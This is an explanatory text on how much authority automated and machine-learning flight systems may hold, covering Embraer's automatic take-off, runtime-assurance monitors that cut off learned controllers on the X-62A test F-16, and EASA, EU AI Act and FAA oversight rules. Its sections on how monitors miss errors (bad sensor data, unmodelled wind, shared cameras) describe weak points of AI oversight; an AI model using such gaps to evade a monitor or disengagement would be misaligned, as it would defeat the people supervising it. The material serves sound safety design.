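The European Cockpit Association's August 2025 concept paper, *Safeguarding Pilot Authority as a Cornerstone of Air Transport Safety*, warns that pilots risk losing the hands-on skills they need in an emergency as systems take over routine operations. Pilots still fly by hand for only a few minutes of an average flight, and those minutes include rotation. If E2TS flew most take-offs, pilots would rarely practise rotation but would still have to take over if the system failed.

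### Where the saved runway goes

ALPA's last objection is that nobody has shown a need for the system. Sidor wrote that the FAA's notice gives better performance and safety as the system's purpose but offers no data to support this. He asked Embraer and the FAA to show that a safety problem exists, and that E2TS measurably reduces it, before the agency writes rules for the system.

Embraer replied that automating the rotation reduces variation between pilots. Its chief technology officer, Luís Carlos Affonso, said the system improves safety and performance. Arjan Meijer, head of its commercial aircraft division, spoke of performance, flexibility, profitability and confidence at difficult airports. These statements do not address the questions about wind shear, engine failure or alerts.

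The safety claim is plausible because pilots do sometimes rotate late, early or too steeply, and a machine that did so less often would prevent some tail strikes and overruns. Airlines could test it by measuring how much rotation varies between pilots in the flight recordings they already collect, then comparing that with Embraer's test flights.

But the two benefits compete, because the same 50 metres of runway that the system saves cannot both stay empty as a safety margin and allow a heavier load. An airline that buys E2TS to carry more passengers out of London City will use up at least part of the margin.

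If the airline calculates a heavier load on the assumption that E2TS will fly the take-off, and the system fails during the roll, the pilot has to rotate by hand in an aircraft that may be too heavy for a hand-flown take-off from that runway. This would break Billings's rule against loading a system beyond what people can manage without the automation.

ALPA asked that Embraer demonstrate compliance with the take-off performance requirements under both manual and automated operation. If regulators required this at the same weight on the same runway, the pilots would always have enough room to take over, but much of the extra payload would disappear because the manual figures would set the limit. Separate distances for each mode would preserve the payload but leave open what happens when the mode changes halfway down the runway. That question seems more important for the FAA than whether the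 automated system can rotate within 1%.

### Choose, initiate, override

The European Cockpit Association (ECA) and the International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations (IFALPA) argue in *Artificial Intelligence in civil aviation* that an AI system should "only present options to a pilot, never a fixed outcome". The system should show how it selected the options and how confident it is in each. The pilot would then choose one, or none, and initiate the action. They also say that if AI feeds its output to other automation, the pilot must be able to override that automation.

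The condition of choice applies before the action, initiation at its start, and override while it runs. An override alone would not satisfy the two organisations. Jalaeian and colleagues argue that the machine may already have shaped the pilot's judgement by the time an override is available.

ECA and IFALPA's second argument is that if a pilot and an AI system share a decision, it may be unclear who is liable for it. They warn that this could encourage people to shift liability away from themselves when another action would be safer. In the King Air, for example, a crew that cancels a working rescue system and then crashes will face harder questions than one that leaves it on, regardless of which decision was better at the time. The organisations want AI to have no more authority or liability than any normal aircraft system. They also consider "black box" systems, whose decisions nobody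 can trace, unsuitable for use aboard aircraft.

The paper's conditions are a useful test of Autoland and E2TS, although the paper is about AI and neither system needs to contain any. E2TS offers one outcome. The pilots start it by pushing the thrust levers forward, but they do that on every take-off, so the movement shows consent to the automatic rotation only if they could also have chosen to fly the rotation by hand. They would have to choose during the briefing, since nobody can compare options in the second before rotation.

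When Autoland starts by itself, it fails the first two conditions because it chooses the airport and initiates the landing. The ECA and IFALPA rule applies to an AI system "whatever the intended capability". Read literally, it would forbid a future version that used a learned system to find the runway by camera, even if the only pilot were unconscious. ECA and IFALPA may not have meant to rule out a rescue. An exception for incapacity would solve this problem, but the system would then have to determine when the exception applied, as in the King Air case.

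### An emergency permission and a routine one

Autoland is allowed to take control when the pilot may be unable to act, so it can meet a lower standard than an everyday autopilot. Without it, an aircraft whose only pilot is unconscious will almost certainly crash. A system that landed safely nine times in ten would be far too dangerous for everyday use, but it would still save most of the people who needed it. The main risk is that it activates when it isn't needed, but a healthy pilot can then cancel it.

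E2TS automates a manoeuvre that trained pilots already perform safely on almost every flight. It also runs far more often than Autoland, which completed one emergency landing in roughly its first five years of service. A hundred aircraft that each make six take-offs a day would make about 219,000 a year. If E2TS failed dangerously once in a million take-offs, that fleet would have such a failure about every four and a half years. ALPA's demand for evidence of benefit is therefore fair for E2TS but would not be for Autoland, where the alternative is much worse.

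During automatic take-off on the E195-E2, an alert pilot may have only a second or two to override the system, so doing so should not require diagnosing a fault or searching for a switch. Autoland allows many minutes, but the pilot reaching for the controls may be short of oxygen, which impairs judgement while leaving people feeling well. That pilot is entitled to take over but may be unfit to do so, like a disoriented fighter pilot who cancels an Auto-GCAS recovery.

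## Learned controllers in a test fighter: a simple monitor that can cut them off

A pilots' union can ask what rule Embraer's automatic take-off system follows in wind shear, but a controller that learned to fly by trial and error has no such rule to look up. In December 2022, the US Air Force and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds military research, nevertheless let learned controllers fly the X-62A VISTA, a two-seat F-16 fighter modified for flight-control experiments. Nobody had proved the controllers safe, so the aircraft carried a simpler system that could cut them off and a pilot who could do the same.

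### Why inspection and testing fall short

Engineers certify conventional flight software by writing down what it must do, tracing each requirement to the code that implements it, and testing the code against the requirement. A neural network's behaviour comes from a large set of numbers adjusted during training, and an inspector can't learn what the aircraft will do by reading them. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) describes one common kind of training, *reinforcement learning*. Over thousands to millions of attempts, a program tries actions in a simulator, receives a reward or a penalty for the results, and adjusts the network to earn more reward.

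Often there is no complete requirement to check the network against. In *Considerations in Assuring Safety of Increasingly Autonomous Systems*, a report for NASA, Alves, Bhatt and colleagues (2018) observe that developers turn to machine learning largely because they cannot write the behaviour they want as explainable logic. The report adds that a badly chosen reward or a change in the outside world can alter what the system does in ways nobody predicted.

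Showing that a learned controller is safe through testing alone would take far too long. Civil aviation rules allow about one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. To show with 95% confidence that a controller meets that standard, engineers would have to fly it for about three billion hours without such a failure. That would take a thousand aircraft, flying day and night, more than 340 years. Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues cite a larger estimate of hundreds of billions of hours. Engineers would also have to start the count again whenever they retrained the network.

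Researchers can mathematically prove some properties of some networks, but *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (October 2026) still describes complete verification of realistic learned systems as out of reach.

### A controller that nobody has to trust

With runtime assurance, engineers apply the proof to the equipment around the learned controller instead of the controller itself. The controller proposes a command, and a monitor checks whether the aircraft would stay safe if it carried out the command. If so, the command passes through unchanged; otherwise, a switch gives control to a backup controller simple enough for engineers to verify. Auto-GCAS is an early example, with a human pilot in place of the learned controller.

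The best-known version is the *Simplex architecture*, which was about 20 years old when *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) appeared. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), its inventors wanted a safe way to test new controllers on critical equipment and to replace control software while the equipment was running. Boeing used a similar idea on the 777. *Certified Control* (2021) describes a complex controller that flies the aircraft and a second controller, based on the control laws of the older 747, that keeps it within the older design's envelope.

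The monitor and backup depend very little on how the learned controller works, so engineers can make the controller more complex, or retrain it every week, without verifying the monitor and backup again. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, count this among the method's main benefits. They also warn that the method is no substitute for having some confidence in the main controller. If the backup has to take over every few seconds, the aircraft may be safe but will accomplish little.

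The standards body ASTM International turned the idea into a standard practice, F3269. The 2017 edition covered uncrewed aircraft, and the 2021 revision extended the practice to aircraft in general. F3269 calls the untrusted part the "complex function", which may be a learned controller or software too complicated to verify in the usual way. The practice surrounds it with a safety monitor, a switch, one or more recovery functions, and a component that manages the data going into them. The manufacturer has to show that these parts keep the aircraft safe whatever the complex function does. A manufacturer can offer compliance with F3269 as evidence to a regulator, though the practice is not a regulation.

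### Where the monitor has to switch

Suppose a small uncrewed aircraft must not cross the edge of its test area. It is flying straight at the edge at 50 metres per second (about 110 mph), and its backup is a level turn at 30 degrees of bank. The radius of that turn is

r = v² / (g × tan 30°) = 50² / (9.81 × 0.577) ≈ 440 m.

As the aircraft turns parallel to the edge, it gets one full turn radius closer. If the monitor and switch take half a second to act, the aircraft covers another 25 metres before it starts to turn, so the monitor has to trigger the switch at least about 465 metres from the edge. At 450 metres, the aircraft is still well inside its area, but this backup can no longer keep it there.

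Hobbs, Mote and colleagues distinguish the *constraint set*, which contains every state in which the vehicle has not yet broken a rule, from the smaller *safe set*, which contains only the states from which it can still avoid breaking one. In their example, a car moving at 100 mph two feet from a wall is in the constraint set, because it hasn't hit anything, but not in the safe set. The monitor has to keep the vehicle from leaving the safe set.

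A slower switch or a weaker backup shrinks the safe set, so the learned controller has less room to fly. The table is based on an assumed square test area two kilometres on each side, with a monitor that switches to the backup at a fixed distance from every edge.

| Delay | Bank angle in the backup turn | Monitor must switch by | Share of the area left to the learned controller |
|---|---|---|---|
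| 0.5 seconds | 45° | 280 m | 52% |
| 0.5 seconds | 30° | 465 m | 29% |
| 2 seconds | 30° | 540 m | 21% |
| 0.5 seconds | 20° | 725 m | 8% |

This calculation does not depend on how good the learned controller is. Even an excellent one would get only 8% of the area if its backup could bank no more than 20 degrees. Speed also affects the result, because the turning radius grows with the square of speed. At 60 metres per second, with the original delay and bank angle, the monitor would have to switch at about 665 metres, so it may need to limit speed as well as position.

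A fixed distance also makes the monitor intervene earlier than necessary when the aircraft approaches the edge at a shallow angle. At 30 degrees, for example, the aircraft can turn away in about 70 metres, including the delay. A monitor that continually simulates the backup turn from the aircraft's current position and heading can intervene much later in such cases. But Hobbs, Mote and colleagues note that these simulations need computing power during the flight and can become less accurate the further ahead they extend.

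### Switching and blending

If a monitor returns control as soon as the danger has passed, the learned controller may steer straight back to the limit, and control may switch rapidly between it and the backup. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues call this *chatter* and warn that it can wear out the equipment that moves the control surfaces. One remedy is to *latch* the backup, which keeps it in control until some condition is met. Auto-GCAS, for example, holds its recovery until the jet is clear of the terrain.

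The Guardrails software in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* avoids an abrupt switch by mixing the two sets of commands:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup's command.

The backup's weight is λ = e^(−βh), where h is the margin that would remain if the backup took over now and β is a constant the designers choose. With β = 0.01 per metre, the backup has 5% of the weight at a margin of 300 metres, 37% at 100 metres and 100% at zero.

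Engineers tested Guardrails on the X-62A in September 2024, in 14 scenarios over five flights. It supervised a human pilot who deliberately tried to break three limits: a load of 0.2 to 4 g, an altitude between 18,700 and 22,700 feet, and a virtual fence restricting the aircraft's horizontal position. The backup maneuver was a level 180-degree turn, as in the example above.

Guardrails kept the jet within the altitude limits and on the permitted side of the fence. The measured load exceeded its limit by fractions of a g because the software capped the commanded load, which the aircraft slightly overshot. The jet also bobbed gently up and down when the pilot kept pushing against an altitude limit. A stronger blend would have reduced the bobbing, but the engineers wanted the pilot to keep some control near the limit. That was reasonable for a human pilot, who may have a good reason to push.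 There is less reason to give a learned controller the same control, although these flights did not test one.

### Learned controllers in the X-62A

The learned controllers, which DARPA calls AI agents, came from its Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme. They had flown simulated F-16s in dogfights before developers loaded them into the X-62A at Edwards Air Force Base, California, in early December 2022, according to DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023). The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) also had its own agents on the aircraft, and counts 12 AI flight tests between 1 and 16 December.

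The ACE project had made 21 test flights by September 2023, according to a Defense Department update reported by DefenseScoop (2024). The team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over those flights, according to the Air Force's account, *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024).

In 2023 the X-62A flew practice dogfights against F-16s with human pilots. The team began with defensive manoeuvres, then moved on to nose-to-nose attacks. Kohler reports that the jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 mph. If that was their closing speed, they were little more than a second apart. DARPA's *ACE* page calls these the first such tests in the air and says demonstrations continued in 2024.

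The agents had control only within tight limits. According to The Air Current, an aviation news site, the Air Force Test Pilot School used a system of "safety trips" that engineers first proved in the late 1990s, and left it unchanged for the AI flights. The system monitors more than 200 limits and, when the aircraft approaches one, disconnects the experimental controller, stabilises the jet and transfers control to a human safety pilot. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot and one of those safety pilots, said that after a trip "things still look like they're going bad initially", before they slowly improve.

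Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues explain that the pilot has time to recover because the trips confine experiments to a smaller envelope than the F-16 can safely fly, leaving a margin. A trip also restores the F-16's ordinary handling, so the pilot takes over a familiar aircraft.

The safety pilots could also disengage the AI themselves, without waiting for an automatic trip. According to Kohler, they never had to do so during the dogfights. This is encouraging, but it does not show how often the automatic trips activated or whether pilots intervened outside the dogfights. Even if no pilot had intervened on any of the 21 flights, the true intervention rate could still be as high as 13% of flights, at 95% confidence. The team also changed the software throughout, so the flights did not all test the same controller.

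Gray called the agents "completely unproven robots", yet the school rated every test as low risk, meaning no riskier than flying an F-16 normally. The team could justify that rating for each new version of the software because the safety trips stayed the same.

### The 2025 and 2026 programme

By December 2025, the X-62A was having its sensors and computers upgraded. Kohler says in *X-62 VISTA begins upgrade program* that the upgrade will let the Air Force test how AI works with combat systems and other aircraft. The Aviationist reported in February 2026 that Lockheed Martin had tested AI for evading missiles on the jet, again with test pilots aboard who could disengage it.

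Two more test programmes followed in April 2026. In HAVE HEAT, AI agents used live data from an infrared sensor to steer the X-62A towards another aircraft. *AI-Driven X-62 Intercepts Crewed Jets in Test*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that Lockheed Martin counted 27 such intercepts of a crewed T-38 training jet in eight flights. The other programme, HAVE HOLIDAYS, put an outside developer's agent on the aircraft. According to Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, it also tested "enhanced safety rules" that stop an autonomous vehicle from exceeding limits set by its users. Kohler does not give the limits or say how often the rules were triggered.

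The work has moved beyond a single experimental jet. In July 2026, DARPA (2026) announced that an AI agent was flying a standard F-16 at Eglin Air Force Base, Florida, under a programme called VENOM. Engineers added a kit that works with the jet's flight controls without changing its core software. A pilot stays in the cockpit and can use one switch to change between human and AI control. DARPA plans to use the VENOM jets to test several agents, and eventually to let human pilots command teams of uncrewed aircraft.

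### What "governable" asks for

In February 2020, the US Defense Department adopted five ethical principles for AI. The "governable" principle requires the department to design AI systems that do their intended job and can detect and avoid unintended consequences. The department must also be able to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that behave in unintended ways. The principle does not specify whether a person or a machine should disengage them.

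Both the safety pilot and the safety trips can disengage the agent on the X-62A. Neither method needs the agent's cooperation, because its commands reach the aircraft only through equipment that can stop passing them on. Being able to disconnect the agent this way is a stronger guarantee than training it to obey, because engineers can test the disconnection without understanding the network.

The tests show less about detecting unintended behaviour. Safety trips detect when an aircraft nears a limit of its envelope. An agent that smoothly intercepted the wrong aircraft could stay inside those limits, so a person would have to notice the mistake. The HAVE HEAT crew knew which aircraft was the target, but a pilot in combat might be relying on the same sensor as the agent.

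The principle also refers to deployed systems, but the X-62A is a test aircraft with a pilot whose main task is to watch the agent. The VENOM switch is also useful because someone is sitting beside it. A pilot who commands several uncrewed aircraft from another cockpit will have less attention for each and cannot take hold of their controls. Disengaging the agent on those aircraft is safe only if another onboard controller can fly them.

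### What the monitor measures

A monitor can act only on what it measures. If the aircraft in the worked example is 50 metres closer to the edge than its navigation system indicates, a monitor set to switch at 465 metres will switch when the aircraft is actually 415 metres away, and the aircraft will cross the edge. Designers can add a margin for errors they expect, but every metre of margin leaves the learned controller less room to fly.

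The monitor's model of the aircraft can also be wrong. Both the Guardrails model and the worked example leave out wind. With a steady 10-metre-per-second wind blowing towards the edge, the same turn needs about 620 metres, including the delay. A monitor set to 465 metres would let the aircraft drift about 150 metres past the edge, even though every component was working as designed.

Hobbs, Mote and colleagues recommend checking that each component is still sending signals and that its values are within a reasonable range. Those checks would catch a dead sensor, but probably not the frozen vanes on Lufthansa 1829, whose readings were reasonable for part of the flight. Extra copies of a learned component may not help either, because the copies can all make the same mistake. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) therefore favours different algorithms or different kinds of sensor. If a monitor gets an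 obstacle's position from the same camera and network as the controller it supervises, one error can affect both.

Engineers also have to weigh false alarms against late interventions, as they did for Auto-GCAS. They can accept more false alarms from this monitor because a learned controller cannot turn it off, whereas pilots can turn off Auto-GCAS if it interrupts them too often. But too many interruptions would still make the aircraft useless for its job.

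### Where the backup has to work

The backup has to work from every state in which the monitor might switch to it. Suppose the test area is a strip 1.5 kilometres wide with a closed end. To turn back at 30 degrees of bank, the aircraft needs twice the turn radius, or about 880 metres, to one side. It has enough room if it is flying along one edge of the strip, but down the middle it has only 750 metres on either side, and the turn will take it out of the area. A monitor that checks only the distance to the closed end will switch to the backup where it cannot succeed. The engineers have to make the monitor intervene before the aircraft enters the strip along the middle, or give the backup a tighter turn, such as one at 45 degrees of bank, which needs 510 metres.

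Engineers normally prove in advance that the backup works throughout the region where it may take over. This is difficult for complicated aircraft and harder when several fly together. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces the advance proof with a check during operation. Before accepting the learned controller's next command, the monitor checks that the backup has a safe plan to follow after that command. If the check fails, the aircraft follows the last plan that passed.

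This makes it possible to use a neural network even as the backup. In simulations of groups of F-16s, the method provably prevented collisions even though the networks sometimes produced unsafe commands. But the check still relies on a model of how the aircraft will move, and an aircraft outside the group may not move as predicted, especially in a dogfight, where the opposing pilot is trying to be unpredictable.

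The last backup on the X-62A is a human safety pilot, who can handle many situations that engineers did not anticipate. The pilot must be conscious and ready, and the monitor must cut off the learned controller while there is still enough height and distance to recover. Without a pilot aboard, software has to recover the aircraft from whatever state the learned controller has left it in.

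## European and US aviation rules: how much authority an AI system may hold

On the X-62A, safety pilots and automatic cutoffs let the Air Force fly AI agents that nobody had proved safe. Airlines can't put a test pilot in every cockpit, so civil regulators must decide beforehand how much a machine-learning system may do and who can stop it. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sorts AI systems into levels by how much authority the user keeps. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sorts automated tasks by whether the pilot has to watch them and whether the pilot could do them instead. EASA has begun turning its levels into rules, while the FAA offers its categories as a basis for discussion.

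### What the AI may do at each EASA level

EASA's Concept Paper Issue 02 (2024) divides a job into four steps: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do and doing it. It sets out six levels of AI system, from 1A to 3B, based on which steps the system takes and how closely a person controls them. EASA also uses a Level 0 for AI that works in the background without dealing directly with a user, according to its paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities (EASA, 2026).

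| Level | What the AI may decide or do | What the human can override |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information, with no link to a decision | Nothing to override |
| 1A | Adds to the information a person receives | The person makes every decision |
| 1B | Helps a person choose between courses of action | The person can reject any suggestion |
| 2A | Carries out actions and may make decisions, within a fixed division of tasks | Every decision and action, at any time |
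| 2B | Makes some decisions without approval and can help reassign tasks during the flight | Every action, at any time |
| 3A | Makes decisions and carries them out | Selected decisions and actions, after an alert, when safety requires it |
| 3B | Makes decisions and carries them out | Nothing, because no user is involved |

EASA defines authority as the ability to make decisions without the other party's approval. Authority in this sense is closer to a permission than to the final authority that European law gives the pilot in command. Under EASA's definition, the user has full authority up to Level 2A, partial authority at Level 2B and limited authority at Level 3A. The user remains accountable for the operation throughout Levels 1 and 2, so a pilot at Level 2B is accountable for some decisions that the system makes without the pilot's approval.

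A Level 1B system might listen to air traffic control and suggest a radio frequency for the pilot to check. A cockpit aid from Kairós Aeroespacial that helps crews compare options may also fit this level. It was a finalist in a contest EASA held in September 2026 (Ryan, 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*). Pilots' associations that want AI only to offer options would limit it to this level.

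At Level 2A, an automatic landing system may decide to continue the landing when the aircraft reaches the height at which a pilot must either land or climb away, but the pilot can still climb away.

EASA had to invent an example for Level 2B: Proxima, a virtual co-pilot for a large airliner with one human pilot. In EASA's scenario, the autopilot fails on a flight from Paris to Frankfurt, and the pilot flies the approach by hand. Proxima monitors the instruments and the pilot, communicates with controllers and can lower the landing gear. It uses sensors and cameras to estimate the pilot's workload, and adjusts its share of the work accordingly. The pilot can override Proxima, but may have little time to notice when this is needed while flying by hand.

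### Cases near the boundaries

EASA counts a system as Level 1B even if it shows the pilot only some of the possible options. The pilot formally keeps full authority, but Jalaeian and colleagues warn that a person may never think of an option the machine has hidden. The levels show who makes the decision but give little indication of how far the machine has already narrowed the options.

The boundary between Levels 1B and 2A is also blurred. EASA keeps the radio aid at Level 1B even if it tunes the radio itself once the pilot accepts the frequency. But this also seems to fit EASA's description of Level 2A, which includes systems that carry out a decision the user has made. EASA notes that automatic tuning would need a different level of assessment from manual tuning, which matters more than the label.

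Levels 2A and 2B differ in who can change the division of work. At both levels, the system can only hold tasks from a fixed list. At 2A, designers also decide in advance which of those tasks it holds in each situation, while at 2B the pilot and the system can redistribute them as they go. This makes the system harder to predict at 2B, because the pilot has to know both how it will control the speed, for example, and whether it is currently controlling the speed at all.

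Each system has one permanent level, based on the most it can ever do. A system that only gives advice on most flights but can steer on some is classified by its ability to steer. Under the 2024 paper, only systems that contain machine learning get a level. MCAS would not have had one, and neither would a version of Garmin's Autoland without machine learning, even though both could do so much without the pilot's approval. An aid that suggests radio frequencies would have a level if it used a neural network.

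EASA also limits AI by how much harm a failure could do. Aviation software is assigned an assurance level from A, the strictest, to E. Software generally needs level A if a failure could be catastrophic and B if it could be hazardous, and EASA does not currently accept machine learning at either level. It accepts networks trained without labelled examples only at level D. These limits restrict learned systems more than the AI levels do, because they exclude even a Level 1 aid if a wrong suggestion could cause a crash and nothing else would catch the error.

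EASA's limit depends on correctly judging how severe a failure would be. A learned function with the "major" rating that Boeing gave MCAS would have fallen within the limit.

### The AI Act's stop function

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, a general law on artificial intelligence, requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, guard against relying on it too much, and disregard or reverse its output. They must also be able to interrupt it with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that halts it in a safe state.

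In flight, that safe state has to include a working fallback. A stop button that left nobody flying the aircraft would halt the system, but it would not meet the requirement for a safe state.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not bind aircraft makers directly, because the Act exempts products under aviation law from most of its obligations. Article 108 instead amends the EU's main aviation regulation. Under the amendment, the European Commission must take into account the Act's requirements for high-risk systems (Chapter III, Section 2), including Article 14, when it writes detailed rules for AI in aviation safety components. That wording leaves room to adapt Article 14's stop function to vehicles that cannot stop in mid-air.

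EASA published its first proposal for such rules, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. EASA describes it as detailed specifications responding to Section 2. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, the proposal covers Levels 1 and 2. At both levels, a person either makes the decisions or can intervene in what the machine does, so every system within the proposal's scope is designed to remain under human control. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* lists human oversight, transparency and safety over the system's whole life among the challenges that the requirements address.

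In its paper for the Asia-Pacific authorities, EASA says human oversight requires a clear and workable human role, including training, responsibility, alerts, override and recovery. It adds that just placing a person "in the loop" is not enough. It suggests that authorities ask whether the expected role is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations. This question would have been useful for assessing Boeing's assumption that a pilot would deal with MCAS in three seconds.

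The proposal is not yet law. The public comment period closed in March 2026, and by 10 September EASA had not yet published its responses, as Ryan reports. A second proposal, planned for 2026, will adapt the general requirements to each part of aviation, but it had not been published by September either. Until it takes effect, manufacturers will know the general requirements but not exactly how they apply to, for example, an airliner's flight controls.

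Conference slides published by EASA (2024) show the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems in products under existing EU safety laws starting 36 months after the Act took effect, in August 2027. The Commission's amendment package of November 2025 sets August 2028 as the latest start date. The delay probably matters less for aircraft than for products the Act regulates directly, because aviation's requirements come through EASA's rulemaking.

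### When the person is remote or absent

EASA (2026) released a third issue of the concept paper in June 2026, open for comment until 12 August. It extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, which the 2024 issue left out. It also explores Level 3, where the user may be remote or absent.

EASA's 2024 paper illustrates Level 3A with a person who supervises a fleet of drones and ends one drone's flight after an alert. The supervisor does not follow each decision, and could not if the fleet were large, so they rely on the alert to know when to intervene. If a drone's software fails to detect a problem, the supervisor may never learn that the flight should be ended.

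At Level 3B there is nobody to alert, which is hard to reconcile with Article 14. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the paper's opening chapters, describes EASA's solution. The post distinguishes *remote oversight*, in which a person steps in when alerted, from *delegated oversight*, in which an independent system monitors in place of a person. Both are meant to satisfy Article 14.

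Delegated oversight resembles runtime assurance in that a separate system monitors the AI, but Article 14 calls for oversight by "natural persons" (human beings). People could choose the limits that the overseeing system enforces and review its records after the flight, but nobody could intervene during it. EASA would have to argue that designing and checking the overseeing system counts as overseeing the AI. That argument is stronger for a small drone over empty fields than for an airliner, where lawmakers presumably wanted somebody to be able to stop the AI.

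The third issue also proposes counting the accidents an AI system prevents when setting its assurance level. According to the blog post, a system shown to make flying safer overall could qualify for a level one step lower, within firm limits and never where a failure would be catastrophic. That benefit could be easier to show for an emergency function like Autoland than for a routine one like automatic take-off.

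EASA has not settled who is responsible at Level 3. The 2024 paper leaves accountability unchanged at Levels 1 and 2 and postpones the question for Level 3. In September 2026, EASA still listed it among the questions authorities should ask applicants. Amy Pritchett argues that a pilot can delegate authority but not responsibility. If she is right, someone else must take responsibility at Level 3B, which has no pilot.

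### The FAA's four kinds of task

The FAA's *Safety Framework for Aircraft Automation* (2025) classifies tasks because, in its view, designers automate tasks rather than whole aircraft. The term "autonomous aircraft" is too broad to help anyone write requirements. An aircraft might hold its altitude without supervision but rely on a pilot to avoid storms. Even "navigating" may need to be split into smaller tasks. The framework covers both conventional automation and AI, in every kind of aircraft from small private planes to drones.

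| FAA category | Can the automation do the task? | Must the pilot supervise it? | Can the pilot do the task? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistive | No, it only helps | Yes | Yes |
| Supervised | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Alternative | Yes | No | Yes |
| Autonomous | Yes | No | No |

Alternative and autonomous automation both work unsupervised, but only alternative automation leaves the pilot a means of doing the task. The FAA bases this distinction more on the cockpit than on the machine because its approval has to cover the pilot as well as the equipment. Alternative automation need not work in all conditions, but the pilot has to keep the skill to do the task. Autonomous automation must work in all conditions, since the pilot has no means of using that skill.

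The computer that meters fuel to a modern jet engine is probably autonomous in this sense. The pilot sets the thrust but usually cannot work the fuel valve by hand. So some tasks on an airliner can be autonomous even with two alert pilots aboard, though few passengers would call the aircraft itself autonomous.

For an autonomous task, the FAA requires automation that reliably identifies and carries out the right behaviour in "all possible operational conditions". The FAA gives no numerical target for this, but a simple calculation shows how much more reliable automation must be without a human backup. Suppose a failure in some task would destroy the aircraft unless the pilot caught it, and only one such loss is allowed per billion flight hours. If the pilot catches 99 of every 100 failures, the automation may fail once every ten million hours. If no pilot can do the task, the automation may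 fail only once every billion hours, so it must be 100 times as reliable.

If pilots are less dependable, the requirement on the automation can be relaxed much less. If pilots caught only one failure in three, as the crews did with MCAS, the automation could fail at most about once in 670 million hours, which is nearly as strict as the standard for autonomous systems. The FAA acknowledges that traditional methods of assessing failures don't consider the range of ways pilots behave. A manufacturer that calls a task "supervised" could therefore overstate how much the pilot can help.

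Besides rare faults, the FAA notes that aircraft sometimes meet conditions that neither the designers nor the operator foresaw, and that pilots then manage with whatever they have. A computer that follows its design perfectly can still fail in a situation the design did not provide for. Testing can't show that a system handles "all possible" conditions, since nobody can list them. Designers would have to choose tasks with few surprises, or limit where and when the aircraft may fly.

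One weakness of alternative automation is that the pilot does not have to watch it but must take over in conditions it cannot handle, possibly after months without practice. Autoland seems to fit this category because it can land unsupervised and a healthy pilot can also land. If the pilot is unconscious, there may be nobody aboard who can fly, and the category does not account for this because it describes only the controls that the designers provided.

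### A teammate or a tool

EASA calls Level 2 "human-AI teaming". One of the FAA's guiding principles is that "Automation is a tool, not a person", and the FAA advises against words such as "teaming" and "assistant". The FAA doesn't single out EASA, but EASA's names for Levels 1 and 2 both conflict with this advice.

The FAA worries that pilots who think of a machine as a person will misjudge what it can do. A human co-pilot who says "I have the radio" will normally also notice smoke. A pilot might expect the same of a virtual co-pilot that says those words in a natural voice, even if it cannot detect smoke. Billings's requirement that pilots have an accurate mental model of the automation supports the FAA's concern.

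EASA states in its 2024 paper that AI systems have a "situation representation", not situation awareness, but it still uses "shared situation awareness" for ease of reading. The term may be harmless in a document for engineers, but in a training manual it would encourage the mistake that the FAA describes.

Still, changing the words would not remove what EASA is trying to regulate. A Level 2B system can exchange tasks with the pilot during the flight, and both need to track who has each task. EASA's rule that a task belongs to either the pilot or the system, never both at once, would be just as useful for a tool. The FAA's framework has no separate category for automation that can change how tasks are divided during flight. It does warn that the combined complexity of many automated tasks can become a significant risk, because the pilot has to predict how they will all behave.

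The FAA uses better terms, while EASA explains more fully how roles change. A manufacturer could follow both by giving the pilot a display that shows whether the pilot or the software has each task, without presenting the software as a colleague.

### Boeing's automatic taxiing under both schemes

Boeing and EASA have tested the European levels on an experimental system that taxis an airliner between the gate and the runway. According to Boeing, a machine-learning component detects and classifies objects and markings. The system receives the ground controller's radio instructions, reads them back and plans a route. The crew checks the route and activates the system, which controls the thrust, nosewheel steering and brakes. When a laser sensor detects an obstacle, the aircraft stops, follows it or goes around it. The pilots monitor the system throughout and can override or disconnect it at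 any time.

Under EASA's scheme, the system is above Level 1 because it steers rather than only advising. Level 2A fits because the division of tasks is fixed and the crew can take over at any time. The exception is the *readback*, in which an aircraft repeats an instruction so that the controller can catch mistakes. The system does this without the pilots' approval, so they have only partial authority over that action, which points to Level 2B.

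The case study in EASA's paper classifies the system as 2A, on the grounds that a system should get the level it matches most closely and that one or two higher-level features should not raise it. This conflicts with the paper's classification chapter, under which a system gets the highest level it meets and applicants are to choose the higher level when in doubt. The chapter does include a warning against splitting a system into functions so small that the level comes out too high, but the warning is for functions the user is not supposed to supervise, and the crew is supposed to supervise the readback.

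The classification also matters for safety. If the system mishears "hold short of the runway" and reads back a clearance to cross, the controller should notice. But if it reads back the correct words and plans the wrong route, the controller will think all is well, and only the crew can catch the error. A brief pause for the pilots' approval would keep the system clearly at 2A but slow its replies on a busy frequency.

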